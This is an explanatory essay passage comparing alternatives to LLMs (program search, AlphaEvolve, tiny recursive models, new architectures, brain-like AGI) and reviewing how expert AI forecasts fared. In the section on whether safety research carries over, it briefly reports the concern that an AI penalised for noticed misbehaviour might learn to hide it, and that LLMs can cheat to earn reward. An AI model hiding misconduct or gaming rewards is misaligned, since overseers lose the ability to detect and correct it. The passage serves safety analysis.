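In program synthesis, a computer writes a program from a description of what the program should do. The description is often a few examples, and the computer searches for a short program that turns every example input into the right output. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, co-founded the start-up Ndea to develop this approach with help from neural networks.

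Suppose a puzzle uses two-by-two grids. In one example, a red square at the top left becomes a blue square at the top right. In another, a red square at the top right becomes a blue square at the bottom right. The computer tries short programs first.

| Program | Result for example 1 | Result for example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the grid clockwise | Red, top right | Red, bottom right |
| Change red to blue | Blue, top left | Blue, top right |
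| Mirror the grid, then change red to blue | Blue, top right | Blue, top left |
| Turn the grid clockwise, then change red to blue | Blue, top right | Blue, bottom right |

Mirroring and recolouring fits the first example by luck, but not the second. Only the last program fits both. A person can read it, and it works equally well on a grid of any size, whereas a neural network trained on two small grids probably would not.

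Program search becomes much harder as the rule gets longer. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) calls the length of the description "the exponent of the search". *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses a programming language for ARC with 160 basic functions, such as turning a grid or filling an area. If every program were a simple chain of these functions, there would be 160² = 25,600 programs of two steps, about 10¹¹ of five steps and about 10²² of ten. A computer that tested a million programs a second would need 29 hours for the five-step programs and 350 million years for the ten-step ones. The actual numbers are higher, because many functions also need a colour, a direction or an object to work on.

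One remedy is a small language. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) explains that such a language excludes most of the programs someone could write in a general language such as Python. The order of the search also matters. *Herb.jl* (2025) describes searches that fill in the gaps of an outline, combine small finished programs into bigger ones, or keep changing random parts of one program. A system can also save useful combinations as new functions. If a ten-step program consisted of five saved pairs, the computer would have to search roughly 10¹¹ candidates instead of 10²².

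People still have to choose the basic functions, and a rule that needs a function they left out becomes very long or impossible to write. The best program of this kind scored about 20% in the 2020 ARC contest. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 then removed or changed puzzles that brute force could solve too easily, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

Many researchers now have an LLM write the candidate programs, which takes far fewer attempts than a blind search. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), with one program per puzzle, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 20.75% of ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and GPT-4.1 solved 8%. Scores rose sharply when models wrote thousands of programs and revised the ones that failed. The paper's system, SOAR, also trains the LLM on its past attempts. A program that gets its own puzzle wrong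 still correctly solves a different puzzle, the one whose outputs it does produce, so failures are useful too. SOAR reached 52%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*.

More searching brings diminishing returns, however. The SOAR paper reports that performance typically rises with the logarithm of the computing used, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. It also reports that the underlying model's ability limits how high performance can go. This version of program search depends directly on an LLM, although program search began as an alternative to neural networks.

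### AlphaEvolve and other hybrids

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with a program that follows exact rules. In AlphaProof, for example, a network proposes proof steps and Lean checks them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, divides the work similarly but produces computer code.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores candidates. If the goal were to fit as many equal circles as possible into a square, the evaluator would check that no circles overlapped and count them. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt, and an LLM suggests a change. The evaluator runs and scores the new program. AlphaEvolve saves the program if it scores well, then repeats the cycle. It keeps several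 separate populations of programs to avoid producing thousands of near-copies of one early success. It can also keep the best short program even if a longer one scores higher.

The programs can also search for solutions instead of being solutions themselves. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians mostly used AlphaEvolve this way. Each call to the LLM takes a lot of computation, but a good search program can then test a huge number of candidates with little computation for each.

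One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. An LLM isn't essential for this kind of discovery. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which used reinforcement learning and contained no LLM, found a method that needs only 47 in arithmetic with only 0 and 1. But AlphaTensor could only search for multiplication methods. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls it a "specialist" and AlphaEvolve a "generalist". The LLM lets a user take on a new problem by writing a new evaluator instead of building and training a new system. It is unclear how often this works because people mostly report the successes, as METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) warns.

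If LLMs stopped improving, AlphaEvolve would keep its present abilities. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the method uses an existing LLM without training it on the problem, so the same model could keep producing discoveries wherever someone wrote a good evaluator. A model with public weights could be used this way even if its developer went out of business. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports competitive results on one set of tests with a single LLM of this kind.

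Improving AlphaEvolve would be harder. Engineers could improve the search or run more of it, but if SOAR's results are typical, the LLM would soon limit further gains. Newer systems give the LLM an even bigger role. In AlphaEvolve, the LLM only suggests changes within a loop that people designed, while in *AgentDiscover* (2026) an LLM agent also runs the search.

### Tiny networks that revise their answers

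*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with about 7 million weights that beat several leading LLMs of its time on ARC puzzles. TRM, which came from a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, contains no LLM and was not trained on text.

TRM works with three lists of numbers, which represent the question, its current answer, and a scratchpad. For a Sudoku, the question is the printed grid and the answer is a complete grid, which is wrong at first. Six times in a row, the network reads all three lists and updates the scratchpad. It then uses the scratchpad to revise the answer. It repeats this cycle three times in each improvement step and takes up to 16 steps. The network has only two layers, but it runs seven times per cycle, so the numbers pass through 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 layers in each improvement step and up to 672 in all. Every pass uses the same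 weights, so the network stays tiny. Training compares the answer with the correct one after every improvement step, which teaches the network to improve whatever answer it has.

After training on 1,000 very hard Sudokus, one version of TRM solved 87.4% of 423,000 others. A larger network that answered in one pass solved none. With two attempts per puzzle, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 37.0% and 4.9%, but Grok 4 had already reached 66.7% and 16.0%. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) presents a recursive model that does better than TRM, but finds all such models far behind Gemini 3 Pro. LLMs have improved a great deal since then.

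Ablations help explain the scores. TRM simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), whose developers credited its success to a brain-inspired design with a slow planning part and a fast working part. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of HRM. Repeatedly revising the answer mattered much more. Allowing one revision in training added 13 points, and networks trained with many revisions did better even when they later had to answer in one pass.

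Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues tested a public copy of TRM in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025). TRM's standard procedure is to make 1,000 versions of each puzzle by turning, shifting and recolouring the grids, attempt them all and take the most common answer. It scored 40% this way, compared with 29.25% for a single attempt at the original puzzle. The answer after the first round of recursion was right 38.25% of the time, and three more rounds raised this only to 40.5%. Recursion therefore seems to help on ARC mainly by making training more effective.

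Roye-Azar and colleagues also gave TRM the wrong identification code for each puzzle, and its score fell to zero. When TRM answers a puzzle, it receives only one grid and the code, not the puzzle's examples. It learned what each code stands for during training, which included the test puzzles' examples but not their answers. Anyone with a new puzzle would have to train the network again, whereas an LLM can read the examples.

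ARC Prize found much the same in HRM, which still scored 31%, down from 41%, after training only on examples from the test puzzles. It concluded that HRM is a form of program synthesis, in which training writes a program into the weights. A researcher from Chollet's start-up led that analysis, so the conclusion suited his employer, but a smaller system, CompressARC, supports it. CompressARC has 76,000 weights and starts afresh on every puzzle. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, it solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card.

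TRM is also narrow in other ways. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, and the best version for Sudoku solved none of the mazes. Adding layers made the results worse, apparently because a larger network memorised the few training examples, so it isn't clear that spending more would make TRM general. It also gives one fixed answer to each question, which works for Sudoku but not for conversation.

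### New designs for language models

Some proposed successors would replace the transformer but keep the language model. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000. A state-space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so 100 times as much text takes 100 times as much computation.

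In the simplest case, the summary is a single number. For each new token, the model might multiply the old number by 0.9 and add something for the token. After ten more tokens, 35% of a token's original contribution remains, and after 100 almost nothing does. A real model has many such numbers, with different rates of forgetting, but it can still lose a phone number it read long ago. Mamba, a design from 2023, reduces the problem by letting each token influence how much the model forgets. Its developers reported that a Mamba language model matched transformers twice its size. Many later models mix the two designs, using a few attention layers to look up exact details. Mamba and attention layers also work outside language, and *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) builds both into TRM.

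Diffusion language models generate text without going from left to right. In the most common kind, training hides random tokens in a text and the network learns to fill them in. To write, it starts with a passage of hidden tokens and fills in some at a time until none are left. In 2025 Google demonstrated one that wrote much faster than its fastest conventional model and did about as well on coding tests. A diffusion language model also came second in the 2025 ARC contest with 16.5%, behind a conventional system with 24%. The second-place team had used a left-to-right model the year before, and *ARC Prize 2025* credits the new design with a substantial improvement.

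If a state-space model replaced transformers, it would still be an LLM, because it would still be a network trained to predict the next piece of text. Diffusion models don't fit that definition exactly, since they predict missing text anywhere in a passage. But they learn from the same text, do the same jobs and could come from the same companies, so it would be odd to call their success the failure of LLMs. Their success would support LeCun's complaint about writing one token at a time, but not the one about learning from text. Chip makers that had designed hardware only for today's transformers might lose more than the LLM companies.

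### A learning algorithm like the brain's

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks LLMs will never be able to found and run a large company or develop a new science without human help. He expects that a different algorithm, which he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), will eventually be able to. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarises his view of the brain. In this view, a learning subsystem starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience, while a steering subsystem, mostly fixed from birth, supplies the goals and rewards, such as pleasure in eating when hungry. An AI that worked this way would resemble MuZero more than an LLM.

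Byrnes's main evidence in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as one learning algorithm repeated many times. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the human genome, so he thinks the algorithm must be fairly simple. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how this algorithm works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

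Byrnes also guesses that training such an AI to human level would take about as much hardware as one gaming graphics card. He speculates that it could go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people within two years, after no more than about 30 person-years of work. LLMs pick up useful skills early by imitating text, whereas a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Byrnes argues that its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems by the time it could do anything that LLMs couldn't.

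The brain is proof that general intelligence is possible without reading the internet, but not that anyone will soon work out how, or that the algorithm would run well on a graphics card. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that a human lifetime of brain activity might amount to 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $200,000. A card that performed 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 95 years to complete them. Byrnes's estimate of a single card therefore looks optimistic unless the brain computes far less than that, but thousands of organisations could afford $200,000. The total is also about 300 times below a training limit of 10²⁶ operations, so a rule that used this limit to halt the largest LLMs would not restrict this research.

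Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, objects in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that weak versions of the algorithm should appear well before strong ones. He expects developers to run the weak versions on huge clusters first and combine them with LLMs, which would make the change more gradual. Another commenter adds that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful by itself. One reply is that people copying the finished algorithm may not get useful partial versions, just as an engineer who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

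Greenblatt also doubts that a simple idea can be perfected quickly. In one of his examples, early versions need 1,000 times as much computing as a brain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), also by Byrnes, quotes an estimate that the computing needed to train an LLM to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction would take ten halvings, or almost seven years. Byrnes answers that LLMs improved this way because they rely so heavily on data and computing, and that a brain-like AI would not. Both views are speculative because there is no such system to examine.

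LLMs' progress has weakened part of Byrnes's case. In 2025 he expected them to remain research tools, like a search engine, rather than become researchers. In February 2026 he told the podcast host Liron, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that "plateau" had been the wrong word for his expectations of LLMs, and that their abilities would have surprised him. He still thinks they will struggle where they have no human examples to learn from. *My research agenda and work* argues instead that developers will give LLMs the human-like abilities they lack.

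The hardware companies already use for LLMs could also help a new algorithm spread quickly. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander predicts that if LLMs stalled, the leading companies would spend a few months trying alternatives and then train the best one on that hardware. He gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as the LLM within three years. He bases this on a rule of thumb that something that has lasted nine years has a 3 ÷ (9 + 3) chance of ending within the next three. The rule uses no knowledge of AI, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

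### Whether safety research would carry over

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that much of the safety work on LLMs would be of little use for a brain-like AI. He says LLMs get most of their abilities by imitating people and pick up ordinary human decency in the same way, so training on human feedback only has to favour some of the behaviour they already show. A brain-like AI would learn that people are polite just as it learned that water runs downhill, without any urge to be polite itself.

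The AI's goals would come from its reward function, the code that determines what counts as success, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write a safe one. If the code penalised bad behaviour whenever people noticed it, the AI might learn to hide it.

Testing would be harder too, because a brain-like AI would keep changing as it learned. If it had spent six months running a company, a weaker AI that people trusted couldn't judge one of its decisions without first learning most of what it had learned in that time. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to find out how the brain makes people care about one another before anyone can build a brain-like AI. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs may help the people trying to replace LLMs, who can present their own work as safer.

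Greenblatt thinks less would be lost. He expects training on human feedback, methods for examining a network's internal workings, and precautions against untrustworthy AI to carry over, since both kinds of AI would be forms of machine learning. He is probably most right about the precautions, because limiting what an AI can access doesn't require knowing how it learned. Training on human feedback is less likely to carry over if Byrnes is right that it works only on a model that already imitates people.

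The difference between the two kinds of AI has also narrowed. LLM developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, and Byrnes accepts that enough of it would give LLMs the same dangerous tendencies as brain-like AI. Research on how to stop an LLM from cheating to earn its reward could then help with brain-like AI too.

### What the candidates have demonstrated

| Approach | Best result described here | Contains a trained LLM? |
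|---|---|---|
| Program search with hand-written functions | About 20% on ARC-AGI-1 | No |
| SOAR | 52% on ARC-AGI-1 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | New results in mathematics | Yes |
| TRM | 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87.4% on hard Sudokus | No |
| State-space and diffusion language models | General language and coding ability | They are language models |
| Brain-like AGI | None | Nobody has built one |

Only AlphaEvolve, which contains a language model, and the new language models handle a wide range of problems. Of the systems independent of language models, TRM is the most impressive for its size, but GPT-6.2 scores more than twice as high on ARC-AGI-1 and can also hold a conversation.

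Byrnes could reply that the right algorithm will look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes everything else. That may be true, but until then nobody could tell it apart from an algorithm that will never work.

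## What experts predicted and how the predictions fared

No experiment can yet settle whether one of these alternatives will overtake LLMs, so people often turn to expert opinion. An expert's opinion deserves more weight if their past forecasts were accurate, and many forecasts about LLMs are now old enough to check.

### The question behind the 76%

The most quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society. For its report *Future of AI Research*, AAAI (2025) convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers and also surveyed the wider community. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked or studied mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and more than half were in North America. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

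That figure may be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose their topics. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body.

The question covered all current approaches, but people often cite the result as a verdict on LLMs. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, for example, reported that 76% doubted the scaling up of large language models. A researcher who thinks every neural network has the same limits could give the same answer as one who thinks only LLMs are limited, though they would disagree about whether the rest of AI could carry on without LLMs. Because the question was only about scaling, someone could also answer "very unlikely" and still expect LLMs to improve for decades through better training. The question did not cover what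 would happen to weather models or robots if LLMs failed.

Another answer now looks mistaken. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned as well as a person. LLMs have since found proofs that mathematicians had sought for generations, using symbolic programs such as Lean mainly to check the proofs.

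### Other surveys

A larger survey, by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, invited about 20,000 researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and 2,778 took part, or roughly 14%. Their median estimate gave a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the median date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such surveys, warns that wording can change the results substantially.

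The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has run repeated surveys since the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. LEAP also includes "superforecasters", who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI. The system had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected it in 2050 if it came at all. Experts had also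 slightly raised their estimates of AI's effect on society since 2025. These forecasts are about AI in general, so they don't show whether the experts expect LLMs or something else to reach AGI.

### Walls that did not appear

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Its forecast about capabilities was wrong. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and LLMs have since gone from struggling with school mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus did better on two other points. He complained that neural networks were unreliable, which they still sometimes are, and he recommended combining them with symbolic programs, which LLM developers now often do.

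The idea returned in November 2024, when several news organisations reported that leading companies were gaining less from larger training runs. OpenAI's unreleased Orion model had disappointed the company's staff. Marcus told TIME that "now it seems like we are stuck", while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "there is no wall".

The reports were right about Orion. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini found it only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. But LLMs kept improving, so it was wrong to read the reports as a forecast that they would stop. OpenAI had already released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, when the reports appeared, and such models reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave a better forecast in the same TIME article. He expected each tenfold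 increase in scale to need new innovations, but he did not expect overall progress to slow.

In his best-known forecast, made at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Yann LeCun gave the current approach three to five years and thought that after five, nobody sensible would use an LLM as the central component of an AI system. This is narrower than the claim it is often shortened to, that LLMs will be obsolete within five years. An LLM that only read instructions for a world model would be consistent with his forecast. He has until January 2030, but after almost two years the trend is against him, because LLMs are still at the centre of all the leading general systems.

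LeCun's other claims are harder to check. In February 2025 he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming into*). Developers have since added so much reinforcement learning that he could say any success came from more than scaling.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. It did not, and three months after that date people were still far ahead of the best models on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

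Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. This isn't true yet, particularly for physical work, but the later date is still a year away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* collects this and similar statements, and Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions made by the heads of AI companies.

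### Panels that were too cautious

Experts on forecasting panels have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict events in several fields. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that the experts gave the results that later occurred on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 24.6%, and that the superforecasters gave them only 9.7%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got.

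The table adds LEAP's later forecasts. The mathematics forecasts come from *Introducing LEAP* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), and the programming forecast comes from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Asked | Subject | Experts' forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI reaches gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% chance | It did |
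| 2025 | Models master the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030 | 23% of experts expected it | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |
| August–September 2025 | AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |
| November–December 2025 | Best score on a test of hard programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
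| April–May 2026 | Longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

The Millennium Prize forecast is the most useful for judging beliefs about LLMs because the panel members explained their answers. Those who gave low probabilities often argued that the LLM approach could not produce the necessary ideas, and several called for entirely new architectures. Those who gave high probabilities mostly thought that improved LLMs with tools such as Lean would be enough. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports the second group. However, some panel members gave low probabilities for a reason unrelated to LLMs: the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication.

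The table probably makes the experts look worse than they are. By 2026, a forecast for 2030 can already have proved too slow, but it can't be proved too optimistic until 2030. The programming result is also less impressive than it looks, because it consists of one model solving five of 15 problems. And an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But the 2022 benchmark forecasts erred in the same direction, so bad luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

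### The case for wide error bars

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), Carlini argued for much less certainty. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if LLMs surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if after five years they had become cheaper and better only in ordinary ways. He thought something between the two was more likely.

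Carlini argues against confidently forecasting a stall because nobody has identified a law that would cause one. Physics explains why a taller tower or a better balloon can't reach the Moon, but for LLMs, critics have proposed a series of limits that the models then passed. Carlini himself was fairly sure around 2021 that predicting the next token could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He therefore asks sceptics to write down in advance what result would change their minds.

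He argues against confident optimism by comparing LLMs to the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. Someone who extended that trend might have expected a lunar base soon afterwards, but the government cut NASA's funding, and nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972. LLMs have also advanced partly through rapidly rising spending, so progress could stop because investors lost patience, even if the method still worked.

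Carlini said that developers training new models on the outputs of current ones within a year or two would be a sign of rapid growth, while more disappointments like GPT-4.5 and a shortage of funding would be signs of a plateau. As of December 2026, the evidence favours growth. Developers now routinely train models on the models' own successful answers, and Anthropic's share sale in November shows that funding is still available. The last barrier Carlini could think of was producing new knowledge, which he admitted was hard to define, but a new proof of a famous conjecture surely counts.

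He also guessed, with 70% confidence, that models would solve any set of tasks that people find trivial but a critic thinks will stay out of reach, and that they would do so within a year or two. ARC-AGI-3 was close to such a test, and models solved it in about six months. But the five-year period he forecast runs until 2030, and despite good results so far, progress could still stall for financial reasons. His error bars are also so wide that they are hard to prove wrong, which makes them more useful as a warning against overconfidence than as a forecast.

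### What forecasters stand to gain

The heads of LLM companies need investors to expect further progress. Amodei said in November 2024 that if Anthropic couldn't produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company". Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". He also said that they use even their warnings about danger to make others depend on them.

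Founders of rival companies have the opposite interest. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, said in 2024 that gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. TIME pointed out that his new company had less money and computing power than its competitors, so an end to scaling would help it catch up. LeCun held his views long before he founded AMI Labs, which suggests that they led him to start the company. But he now has to raise money by arguing that LLMs are not enough.

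Academics have less money at stake, but they aren't neutral either. A professor who has spent 20 years on symbolic reasoning has a reputation and grants to protect. Most academics also can't see what companies have built but not yet released. Marcus writes books criticising the industry and has a public reputation as a sceptic. Carlini disclosed that he would join Anthropic the following week, though his essay considered the possibility of a plateau at length and sympathetically.

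Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that people who believe in the present techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. This would make people at companies more optimistic than those at universities, even if everyone gave their honest opinion.

LEAP found little sign of such a gap below the level of company heads. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, such as economists and industry staff, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which is too few to show that staff at the leading laboratories agree with other experts.

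Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed that AI threatened humanity's existence. He later served on AAAI's own panel. If many sceptics also declined, the two surveys would differ partly because different people answered them.

### Two questions, two weights

Expert opinion deserves some weight on whether LLMs will stall, but not much on when. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule. For the next year or so, the recent trend in LLM capabilities is therefore a better guide than any one expert. But a rule that extends a trend can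 never predict the trend's end. Experts are more useful for identifying what might end it, such as a shortage of data, computing power or money.

People who predict benchmark results well may not be as good at answering larger questions. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the accurate forecasters did not share a view of the future that others could adopt.

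There are hardly any expert forecasts of what would follow a stall, because the large surveys described here didn't include that question. The closest substitute is what practitioners said during the scare of November 2024. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* quotes Sophie Lebrecht of the Allen Institute for AI, who expected developers to concentrate on particular uses. A model that reads X-rays, she said, doesn't need facts such as how many legs a centipede has. Timothy Martin of Yseop, which makes writing software for the science industry, thought his company could do a lot with the models it already had.

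Both had an interest in specialised products, and they were discussing a slowdown in model quality, not a loss of funding. Private AI investment more than doubled the year after the reports, but LLMs soon resumed their rapid progress, so this shows only that investors can ignore a few months of bad news. Delangue's forecast that other AI would survive an LLM crash is also untested. Earlier failures and current funding are better evidence on this question than any expert's confidence. A useful survey would ask the people who make weather models, robots and software that reads scans which funders, chips and tools they would lose if LLMs stalled, and how long they could continue without them.
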